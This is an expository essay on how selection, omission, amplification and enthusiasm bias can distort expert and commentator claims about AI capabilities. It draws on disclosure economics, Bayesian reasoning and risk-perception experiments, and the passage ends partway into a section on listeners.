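# Selection and enthusiasm bias in expert and commentator judgements about AI capabilities

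## How a favourable picture of AI can arise without anyone lying

Few people have time to test a new artificial intelligence (AI) system on more than a handful of tasks, so most learn what AI can do from researchers, executives, journalists, investors and programmers. These people make capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can, cannot or soon will do a given task. Selection bias, the error of judging a whole by an unrepresentative part, can affect the picture these claims give in two ways. The people who speak publicly about AI may differ from others who know about it, and what they report may not be representative of what they have seen.

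The problem is most serious with enthusiasts, commentators whose statements about a technology are nearly always favourable. With them, as with sceptics, readers need to ask whether they leave out contrary evidence, whether an outsider can detect the selection, and how much to adjust the weight given to what they say. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which discusses AI tools for democratic deliberation, treats overclaiming and underclaiming as opposite errors. It classes enthusiasts as overclaimers, along with people who expect AI to destroy humanity, because both groups exaggerate what the systems can do. Underclaimers look at the limits of current systems and overlook their steady improvement.

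### Four filters

A hypothetical product test shows how far the picture of an AI tool can depart from the facts even when everyone tells the truth. A firm with 1,000 employees is considering an AI tool for office work. If every employee tried it on ten tasks, 300 would be impressed, 300 indifferent and 400 disappointed. The tool would complete six of the ten tasks for each impressed employee, four for each indifferent one and two for each disappointed one, which is 38% of all tasks across the firm.

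In practice the firm asks for volunteers. People have some idea beforehand whether such a tool will suit them, so two thirds of those it would impress sign up, but only a third of those it would leave indifferent and a quarter of those it would disappoint. The tool impresses half of the resulting 400 testers and completes 45% of their tasks. Selection into the field works the same way, because people who expect much of a technology are more likely to work on it and so to count as experts.

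AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about forecasts of human-level AI. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of published predictions, the median researcher in artificial general intelligence (AI meant to match people at all kinds of tasks) predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. The gap fits the argument but does not prove it, because the samples were small and, as AI Impacts concedes, the optimists may have known more.

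Funding can have the same selection effect. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2022), which draws on the history of medicine and on formal modelling, argues that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting any individual researcher. The argument assumes that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards merit. A company can then fund people whose honest methods already tend to produce results the company likes. The funding helps those people get more done, and their success helps spread their methods.

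Most of the firm's 400 testers say nothing in public. Selection into speaking means that, among people who know, those with some views are more likely to speak than those with others. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimated that Blockbuster.com customers posted a review of a film with probability 0.32 if they were satisfied, 0.23 if indifferent and 0.06 if dissatisfied. At those rates, 64 impressed testers, 23 indifferent ones and 6 disappointed ones speak up. Impressed people now make up more than two thirds of the speakers, though they would make up 30% of the firm. The tool completed 52% of the speakers' tasks.

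When people choose whether to give an opinion, complaints can be overrepresented as well as praise. In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) gave a music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it from one to five stars. Sixty replied, with a mean rating of 3.12; only 3% gave five stars and 7% gave one. On Amazon, where reviewers had chosen both to buy the same CD and to review it, the mean was 3.54, almost half the reviews gave five stars and 17% gave one. Hu and colleagues attributed the higher mean to purchasing, since people who expect to dislike a CD seldom buy it, and the excess of extreme ratings to people with moderate opinions not posting reviews. One CD and 60 student ratings are a thin basis for exact figures, but one-star and five-star ratings were both more common on Amazon.

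A similar filter applies to predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest have no reason to, so their predictions go uncounted. People who expect human-level AI soon are also more worried about it and talk about it more. From a rough comparison of volunteered statements with survey answers, AI Impacts estimated that such biases together shift the median forecast by less than a decade.

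Suppose that, of the 93 speakers at the firm, the 64 impressed testers describe every success and no failure, while the other 29 describe everything. The impressed testers are engaging in selective omission, which means reporting favourable observations and leaving out unfavourable ones without saying anything false. This is a harsh assumption, and evidence is needed to establish whether real enthusiasts behave this way. In the example, the impressed testers leave out 256 failures, which sharply raises the share of successes among the reported tasks, to 72%. Their reports omit the denominator, the total number of attempts, including failures, from which the reported successes come.

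Finally, the press and social media amplify some statements more than others. If each reported success reaches four times as many readers as each reported failure, 91% of the reports readers see are successes.

| Stage of the invented test | Successes | Failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the firm tries the tool | 3,800 | 6,200 | 38% |
| Only volunteers try it | 1,800 | 2,200 | 45% |
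| Only some volunteers speak | 488 | 442 | 52% |
| Impressed speakers leave out failures | 488 | 186 | 72% |
| Successes reach four readers, failures one | 1,952 | 186 | 91% |

Omission and amplification account for most of the effect here, but only because of the rates chosen for them. Different rates would change their share, and a platform on which complaints spread faster than praise would lower the final figure.

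*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) uses a computational model to test whether truthful reporting limits the damage from amplification. Events in the model vary along a bell curve. A journalist sees them all and chooses which to report, and a reader updates on the reports by the rules of probability, assuming they are a fair sample. When the journalist reports only extreme events, the reader ends up with distorted beliefs even though every report is true. A mistaken public idea of what is normal makes the distortion worse, because it affects which events look extreme enough to report. Giving equal space to both sides can also mislead the reader, which counts against the common remedy of quoting one enthusiast and one sceptic. Because the readers are simulated, the results don't provide an estimate of how much actual coverage of AI distorts beliefs.

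### Three kinds of capability claim

How much the filters matter depends on what a speaker is claiming, because some claims are much easier to check than others.

A demonstrated result is a claim that a system did a particular thing, such as translating a text or finding a fault in a program. Other people can examine the output or repeat the test, and once they have, the speaker's temperament no longer matters. But to know how often the system fails at similar tasks, a reader also needs to know how many it attempted.

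The test may also be faulty. In 2018 researchers claimed that machine translation had reached parity with human translation, but later work traced the claim to an inappropriate experimental set-up. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* uses the case as an example and adds that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. Even so, the researchers were reporting a result, and they lacked support for it in 2018. A prediction that parity was a few years away would have been a different and better claim.

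People who call an AI system useful are claiming that it helps, for example that it saves time or is worth its price. Checking this claim takes a trial that compares similar work done with and without the system, because looking at a few outputs isn't enough. Without such a trial, honest people can disagree for a long time, partly because they do different work.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is an example. OpenAI advertised the model as having Ph.D.-level expertise. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025), some people with early access praised it, with caveats; the developer Simon Willison named it a new favourite and called it "competent". Within days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), ordinary users were complaining that it struggled with basic tasks and that they could no longer choose older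 models such as GPT-4o. The users who complained had also selected themselves, and some of their anger was about losing a product they liked, which has little to do with what GPT-5 could do. Their complaints are therefore not an unbiased check on the early praise.

To check a forecast about AI, somebody has to record the predicted event and date, then score the forecast once the date has passed. Forecasts that AI will not do something by a certain date need recording too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human) by 2029. The MIRI dataset lists this as a prediction by Kurzweil but leaves out Kapor, who bet that it would not happen. AI Impacts points out that such a collection leans towards early dates, whatever the forecasters in it believe.

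Speakers often combine the three kinds of claim. "It wrote my whole program, it's better than a junior colleague, and in two years nobody will hire one" contains one of each, and a reader who confirms that the AI wrote the program has learned little about future hiring.

### What a favourable statement is worth

Where a direct check is not available, the reader has to decide how far the statement alone should change their mind. Probability theory has a standard tool for this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how probable the statement is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for combining them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives, is a multiplication:

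posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the statement, and posterior odds the odds afterwards.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a new AI tool can handle a firm's customer letters. A reviewer then praises the tool. This reviewer praises 80% of the tools that can do their job and 20% of those that cannot, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The reader's odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. If an identically worded review came instead from someone who praises 95% of the tools that work and 90% of those that do not, the ratio would be about 1.06, and the reader's estimate would rise only from 25% to 26%.

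*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* uses a coin example to show that what we can infer from a true report depends on how the speaker chooses what to report. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. If the reporter picked those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which brings them to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. But if the reporter always mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The three heads each double the odds and the seven tails each halve them, which gives odds of 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

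The evidence to update on is therefore that a speaker with certain habits chose to say this. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the older essay behind the example, on the site Read the Sequences, states that rule but warns that a reader who dismisses every unwelcome argument as filtered will never learn anything from an opponent. A harder problem is that readers of AI commentary seldom know a speaker's habits. They can guess at them by comparing the speaker's reports with those of everybody else who watched the same flips. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* notes that this stops working when well-meaning people all select in the same direction, because then nobody's reports stand out.

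### Favourable and right

Enthusiasm can still be accurate. A person may consistently speak well of a technology because it keeps succeeding, and when progress is fast, an accurate observer will sound like an enthusiast for months.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias helps distinguish the two cases. Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* gives the example of a coin that is biased because it departs from the standard set by fair coins. A favourable picture does not depart from the standard of correctness if the facts are favourable. A review in Public Discourse (2023) describes a mixed case that Kelly's account also allows, in which a biased process yields an unbiased outcome, as when a single city happens to be perfectly representative of the whole country.

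Two hypothetical commentators each cover twenty AI products, nineteen of which work. One tries every product and praises the nineteen. The other praises all twenty and would have done so whether or not they worked. The second commentator is biased but still right nineteen times, because most products in that period worked. The first commentator's praise is strong evidence that a product works (a high likelihood ratio), while the second's is no evidence (a ratio of one). They disagree about only one product, so a reader who missed that review could not tell them apart. If nineteen of the twenty products had failed instead, a careful commentator and one who dismissed everything would be just as hard to distinguish, because they would disagree only about the product that worked.

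## What theory says about praise, silence and criticism from a committed speaker

Economists have an argument that selective omission should not work. It fails for most commentary on AI, but the way it fails shows when a reader should treat silence as bad news. Suppose a company has run its new AI system through a public test and can either publish the score or keep quiet. Readers who know the company has a score will wonder why it hasn't published it, and once they think that through, the company gains nothing by keeping quiet.

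### Why all the facts should come out

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples. They know the seller has counted them, and they can count them too after the sale, so the seller can be vague but can't get away with lying. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more could have promised more and charged a higher price. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have mentioned them. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to write the exact number.

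Economists call this process unravelling. Kevin Smith of Stanford University illustrates it in the lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, a sensible guess for everyone else is 2.9, the middle of the remaining range. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by revealing theirs. That lowers the guess for the silent students to 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs too, and so on down to the bottom.

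Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Against such a buyer, even a salesman with no scruples about hiding data does best by disclosing everything.

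One-sided speakers would be harmless in AI commentary if it met the several conditions this argument depends on. One is that people can check the facts. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A score on a fixed set of tasks is like the diamond's weight, while OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as having Ph.D.-level expertise is more like the doctor's claim.

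Disclosure also has to be free. Suppose AI systems' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth the same to a company, and publishing a score costs the value of ten points. The cost model in Smith's lecture implies that companies scoring below 20 stay silent. Readers assume a silent company scored 10, the average of that group. A company scoring exactly 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with the same 10 after paying the cost.

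*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how disclosure can also break down when speakers don't know what their audience wants to hear. A developer who can't tell whether customers would prefer a cautious system or a bold one may say nothing about either quality.

### When nobody can tell whether the speaker knows

The condition that AI commentary breaks most often is that listeners know the speaker has the information. Milgrom noted that the proof makes a strong assumption here, since it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer can't do so for others to explore. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the model that Smith's lecture presents from this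 work, some managers have no news and can't prove that they have none.

To see why this stops the unravelling, imagine 100 companies with AI systems whose true scores on a test would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Seventy-five have run the test. The other 25 have not, and readers can't tell which companies these are. The untested systems are no better or worse on average than the tested ones.

Suppose at first that all 75 publish their scores. Only companies without a score are then silent, so readers assume a silent company would score the average, 50. Every company that scored below 50 would therefore rather be silent too. If they all stop publishing, the average among the silent companies falls to 35, and those with scores between 35 and 50 go back to publishing. The cut-off settles at about 33, with 50 companies publishing and 50 silent. Half of the silent companies have no score and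 would average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Together they average about 33, which is what readers assume, so only companies that scored below that gain by hiding their scores.

Readers in this example judge the silent companies correctly on average, but they can't tell which ones are hiding a result. They also underrate the 25 companies that never ran the test. Companies can hide more when it is more plausible that a silent company never ran the test. The cut-off would fall to 20 if only one company in sixteen had not run it, and rise to about 41 if half had not.

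When a commentator writes nothing about an AI system's performance on legal documents, readers have no good way to tell whether the commentator never tried it on them or tried it and got poor results. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for a developer's silence. Smith doubts that the model fits companies' earnings forecasts, because a firm almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings. It is similarly hard to believe that a large AI laboratory has never run a well-known test on its own model. So a missing score in a laboratory's announcement is stronger evidence of a poor result than the same gap in a commentator's post.

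These models probably exaggerate how much people hide. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, and suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. A commentator who wants readers to keep trusting the praise has a similar reason to admit some failures.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. This inference only works if the buyer knows how many pieces of data there were. A mediocre AI system might produce an excellent result on one task in ten. If its developer tries 200 tasks, there will be about 20 excellent results, more than enough for a demonstration of five. If the developer tries only ten tasks, the chance of getting at least five excellent results is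 about 1 in 600. Five excellent results are strong evidence against mediocrity if they came from ten attempts, but almost no evidence if they came from 200. A viewer who sees only the demonstration doesn't know how many tasks the developer tried.

### When silence is evidence

Commentators seldom stay completely silent, and more often praise something while leaving out the point that matters most. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) analyses the case of James, who is applying to study mathematics at university. In his reference, his mathematics teacher writes only that James is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, yet most people would think less of James's chances after reading the reference.

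This looks like a problem for probability theory, because favourable evidence, however weak, should never lower belief in a claim. Harris and colleagues solve it by giving the speaker three options instead of two. The teacher can write that James is good at mathematics, can write that he is not, or can write nothing about it. The third option has its own likelihood ratio:

probability of saying nothing if the claim is true ÷ probability of saying nothing if the claim is false

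Silence counts against the claim when this ratio is below one. A mathematics teacher who likes James and doesn't lie would almost certainly have mentioned James's ability if he had any, so the ratio is well below one. A personal tutor who sees James once a term and doesn't teach mathematics would leave it out either way, so the ratio is about one and the same reference does James no harm. The remark about punctuality also does no harm if the teacher has already praised his mathematics, because nothing important is missing. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), the later journal version, describes the negative change in belief as an inference from critical missing evidence.

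A speaker's silence is evidence against a claim only if, were the claim true, the speaker would know it and say so. A railway company meets both conditions when it publishes a timetable, so passengers conclude that a train doesn't stop at a station the timetable leaves out. An AI researcher writing a short post about a new model may meet neither. The researcher may not have tried the task in question, may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or may have been writing about something else.

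How bad the news is when a speaker stays silent also depends on how willing the speaker is to criticise. Suppose a reviewer has used an AI coding assistant for a month. If its code is reliable, the reviewer says so 80% of the time and otherwise doesn't mention reliability. If the code is unreliable, a candid reviewer says so 70% of the time, wrongly calls it reliable 5% of the time and says nothing 25% of the time. Silence from this reviewer lowers a reader's belief that the code is reliable from 50% to 44%. A reviewer who dislikes criticising might treat reliable code the same way but, when the code is unreliable, say so only 15% of the time, call it reliable 5% of the time and say nothing 80% of the time. Silence from this reviewer lowers the reader's belief from 50% to 20%. Silence on the main point is therefore worse news from a well-informed enthusiast than from a frank reviewer, provided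 that the enthusiast avoids false praise.

When a speaker prefers to report bad news, the inference is reversed. If a well-informed sceptic reviews the same assistant and complains only about its price, that is mildly good news about its code. Real listeners may not draw such inferences, but *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) reports experiments in which weak evidence backfired only with people who expected the speaker to show the strongest evidence available.

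### Praise and criticism from someone who nearly always praises

Some enthusiasts praise almost everything, including systems that don't deserve it. Suppose an enthusiast praises 98% of strong AI systems and 90% of weak ones, while a discriminating reviewer praises 80% of strong systems and 30% of weak ones. Both criticise the systems they don't praise. Before hearing from either, a reader thinks a new system is 50% likely to be strong.

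Praise from somebody who praises nearly everything is weak evidence. The enthusiast's praise raises the reader's belief that the system is strong to only 52%, while the discriminating reviewer's raises it to 73%. The enthusiast criticises only 2% of strong systems but 10% of weak ones, so the enthusiast's criticism has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2, and lowers belief to 17%. The reviewer's criticism has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, and lowers belief to 22%.

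| Speaker | Praises strong systems | Praises weak systems | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Discriminating reviewer | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Committed sceptic | 10% | 2% | 83% | 48% |

The reverse is true of the sceptic in the last row, whose criticism is almost uninformative and whose rare praise is the strongest recommendation in the table.

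The enthusiast's praise should have almost no effect on what the reader believes, but it should not make the reader more doubtful. Praise counts against a system only if the speaker is more likely to praise weak systems than strong ones, which must be rare. Readers tired of hype often make the mistake of thinking a system less likely to be excellent because an enthusiast called it excellent. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely before hearing the praise should still think it about 50% likely, and a reader whose belief had already risen to 90% after a good trial should stay at about 90%. When faint praise counts against a claim, the evidence is the information the speaker left out, not the praise itself.

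Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult biased advisers, even when their advice is no easier to get and the decision maker does not value the bias for its own sake. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this idea to foreign policy. Myers argues that when an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

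In the example, though, the enthusiast's criticism is only slightly more informative than the reviewer's, and it is much rarer. If half of the systems are strong, the enthusiast criticises 6% of all systems and the reviewer 45%. A reader who always believed the enthusiast would judge 54% of systems correctly, compared with 75% for a reader who always believed the reviewer. Enthusiasts' criticism is worth watching for, but it is too rare to be a good reason for relying on an enthusiast alone.

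Rarity alone doesn't make criticism informative either. If an enthusiast praises 98% of strong systems and 97% of weak ones, criticism lowers the probability that a system is strong only from 50% to 40%, because the enthusiast criticises strong and weak systems almost equally often. Seemingly unexpected criticism may also have been predictable. For example, an AI enthusiast who works for one developer may have a strong incentive to criticise a competitor's model.

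The enthusiast in the table is both lenient and bad at telling strong systems from weak ones, but a lenient reviewer can still be informative. Gill and Sgroi (2010), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, separate leniency from expertise by comparing soft and tough reviewers with equal expertise, which they measure as the gap between the share of good products a reviewer passes and the share of bad ones. The discriminating reviewer's gap is 50 percentage points. A soft reviewer with the same gap could pass every strong system and half of the weak ones. Praise from this reviewer would raise belief that a system is strong from 50% to 67%, and criticism would prove it weak. A tough reviewer with the same gap could pass half of the strong systems and no weak ones. Praise from this reviewer would prove a system strong, and criticism would lower belief only to 33%.

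Gill and Sgroi also ask which reviewer a company should pick before a launch. In their model, the company always does best with either the softest or the toughest reviewer available, and the toughest is best when buyers start out doubtful and have little information of their own. A company with a bad product makes the same choice as a company with a good one would, so buyers can't learn about quality from the choice of reviewer. If the model is right, early access for friendly reviewers is a reason to discount their praise but not a sign that the product is poor.

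A biased adviser's usefulness also depends on what the listener would do without advice. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a model of a policymaker who leans towards a project. Advisers know how good the project is but differ in how much they like it, and each recommends it only if it is worthwhile by their own standards.

Suppose a manager thinks an AI system could be worth anywhere from −8 to 12 units to the firm, with every value equally likely, so that its expected value is 2. An enthusiast who values any such system 6 units more than the manager does will advise against it only if it is worth less than −6 to the manager. After that warning, the manager should expect a value of −7 and not buy the system. A sceptic who values it 10 units less than the manager does will advise against it unless it is worth more than 10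 to the manager. If the sceptic advises against it, the manager can still expect a value of 1 and should buy the system.

The manager gains an average of 2 units with no advice, 2 with the sceptic's advice, 2.7 with the enthusiast's, and 3.6 with advice from somebody who shares the manager's leaning. For a manager who leans against the system, the sceptic and the enthusiast swap roles, and the manager can ignore the enthusiast's praise.

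Suen (2004) points out in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that advice from like-minded people tends to reinforce what the listener already believes. Opinions can then polarise, and the bias can become permanent if information takes time or money to get. This can happen even if each person chose their adviser sensibly.

### How honest results add up to a biased whole

So far the listeners have known roughly what kind of speaker they faced. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, instead model listeners who don't allow for selection. Their example is the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising the research that favoured it. The industry put much of its effort into promoting studies by independent scientists.

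The model has scientists, policymakers and one propagandist. The scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that is in fact slightly better. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it several times and share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The policymakers start out doubtful about the new treatment, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

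In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody in the model fakes a result or fails to publish one. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

A single round shows how this can happen. Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, everyone knows that the true rate is either 60% or 40%, and 20 scientists each test it on ten patients. About three of them will see four or fewer successes by chance. Each of those results cuts the odds that the treatment is better by more than half, and the three together divide the odds by at least 11. A typical result, six successes in ten, multiplies the odds by only 2.25. A policymaker who hears the three poor results from the propagandist and one typical result from a scientist therefore ends the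 round further from the truth. A policymaker who hears from all 20 scientists still reaches the right conclusion. In the simulations, too, policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

The propagandist in this example relies on small tests. If each scientist tested 100 patients, only about one in 50 would see fewer than 50 successes, and the propagandist would have little to pass on. AI commentary is full of small tests, because most people who post about a system have tried it on only a few tasks. An account that reposts only impressive results, or only blunders, can have the same effect as the propagandist even if its owner doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair can also have this effect.

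The simulations show that selective sharing can have this effect, but they don't measure how often it does. The simulated policymakers are also unusually easy to mislead because they ignore the propagandist's motives and can count the same result twice, once from the scientist who produced it and once from the propagandist. A reader with Milgrom's extreme scepticism would be much harder to fool.

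Wide reading is a good defence against selective sharing, but it doesn't help against the selection by funding that *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* describes, because that skews the research itself. Suppose 100 laboratories study whether an AI tutor helps pupils. Half test pupils right after the lesson and get a favourable result 70% of the time. The other half test a month later and get one 30% of the time. Both methods are reasonable, and if every laboratory publishes one study, half the studies are favourable.

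The tutor's maker now funds the laboratories that test right after the lesson, and they publish three studies each. This makes 60% of published studies favourable, although no researcher has changed a method or hidden a result. If a new generation then replaces these researchers and splits between the two methods in proportion to the studies published with each, three laboratories will test immediately for every one that waits. With the funding still in place, 66% of the next round of studies will be favourable.

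According to the paper, independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions, even though it is the obvious remedy. In the example, an independent funder who rewards the laboratories with the most publications will give most of the money to those the company has already helped. Someone who reads every published study will still form too favourable a view, unless they notice that the results depend on when the researchers tested the pupils and then consider the two groups of studies separately.

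## Experiments on one-sided speakers and their listeners

In models of disclosure, speakers know what they are leaving out and listeners wonder why. Experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions. Some people who describe a technology one-sidedly believe their own account, and many listeners never think about what they haven't seen, even when they know how the source chose what to show them.

### Liking a technology and judging its risks

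Among technologies in use, risk and benefit tend to rise together, if they are related at all, because few societies tolerate something dangerous that does no good. Yet people usually think a technology is safer the more useful they think it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this to general liking. People who liked an activity tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, while people who disliked it did the opposite. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their overall feeling about a thing as a short cut instead of weighing its good and bad sides separately, and named this the affect heuristic.

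The 1994 result might have arisen because people weighed risks and benefits carefully and then reported the net balance on both scales. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that if people were instead relying on a feeling, hurry should strengthen the pattern, because it leaves less time for careful weighing. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants, and gave 28 of the students about five seconds for each rating.

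For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. Correlations range from −1, when one rating always falls as the other rises, to 1, when both always rise together, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the rest. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the rest. A second analysis compared the ratings each student gave to different items and found a smaller gap, with averages of −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the rest. That difference was of borderline statistical significance.

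The second experiment is better evidence because it changed people's opinion of either risk or benefit and measured the effect on the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then rated them again after reading a short text about only one side of each. One text argued that nuclear power's risk was low, describing its safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave them no new reason to rate the benefits higher.

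The effect was less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The effect reappeared in three of the four conditions.

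| What participants read | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology does little good did not come to think it more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Participants might instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

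The participants were giving their own opinions in a questionnaire and had nobody to persuade, so the experiments are evidence of sincere one-sidedness. Someone who has watched an AI system do something useful may honestly think it safer than before, despite having learned nothing about its safety. The shifts were modest, but a single short text produced them, and the experiments did not measure the effect of years of enthusiasm.

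### The same pattern in opinions about AI

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as create many jobs or come to see humans as a threat. People who rated the risks higher on average rated the benefits lower. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts.

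The design may account for some of this. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so someone who happened to draw alarming ones would give high risk and low benefit ratings without disliking AI in general.

Another result in the same survey matters more for capability claims. Experts who thought the developments more beneficial also thought them more likely to happen, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.14 among the public. This could be because experts' hopes influenced their forecasts, or because experts who knew of a promising line of research had good reasons both to expect a development and to see its uses. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts partly through their own contacts and asked those experts to pass the invitation on, so the correlation may not hold for AI researchers in general.

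*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.52 between risk and benefit, this time across topics. This is weaker evidence of bias because some imagined uses of AI really would be both dangerous and useless.

Other work on AI suggests the opposite. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, which draws on evidence from China, cites a growing number of studies in which people rate AI high on both benefit and risk. In the survey behind *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, people who saw more risk in medical AI had a more favourable attitude to it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Correlations can't settle whether liking AI makes people see less risk. Testing that would take a version of the Oregon experiment with texts about AI.

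### Leaving out the other side on purpose

Essay writers, unlike people answering a questionnaire, have to decide what to include. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, studied myside bias, which is writers' habit of excluding the other side's case. They assigned 86 participants to argue for or against their preferred side of a proposal. They told some to do balanced research and let the others research as they liked. Those told to do balanced research made significantly more use of the other side's material.

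Wolfe and Britt also found that participants' notes predicted how one-sided their essays would be, but their search patterns did not. Much of the selection therefore seems to have happened when participants decided what to note down, rather than while they were searching.

Leaving out objections need not be dishonest, even if it sounds deliberate. Participants who defined a good argument as one that can be "proved by facts" were the most prone to it. A writer who holds that view may see no point in reporting objections, believing that the facts have already settled the matter. An AI enthusiast who posts one successful result after another could think the same way and feel scrupulously factual.

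*Myside bias in thinking about abortion* supports this reading. Participants evaluated notes that hypothetical students had made before a discussion. Most rated notes with all the arguments on one side above notes covering both, even when the one-sided notes opposed their own position. People who preferred one-sided notes also tended to argue one-sidedly themselves. They apparently thought one-sided notes showed good preparation, since merely wanting their own side to win would have given them no reason to admire one-sidedness in an opponent.

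The purpose of a discussion can also change what people include in their writing. In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) studied dialogue aimed at consensus. They link this kind of dialogue to writers addressing claims that challenge their position, reconciling those claims with their own view, and using points their partners had raised. They warn teachers against relying too heavily on persuasive exercises.

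These results make it risky to infer what AI commentators believe from what they publish in one format. A product launch or a conference talk encourages a speaker to argue one side. The same speaker might give a balanced answer to a colleague who asks which tool to buy. If so, the talk is better evidence of what the speaker thinks a talk is for than of what the speaker has noticed. But the participants in these studies did tasks that researchers had set, so the results don't show how often professional commentators leave things out.

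### Listeners who forget what they haven't seen

Omissions do little damage if listeners allow for them. Enke (2020) tested whether listeners do so in *What You See Is All There Is*, using a task where correcting for them takes only simple arithmetic.

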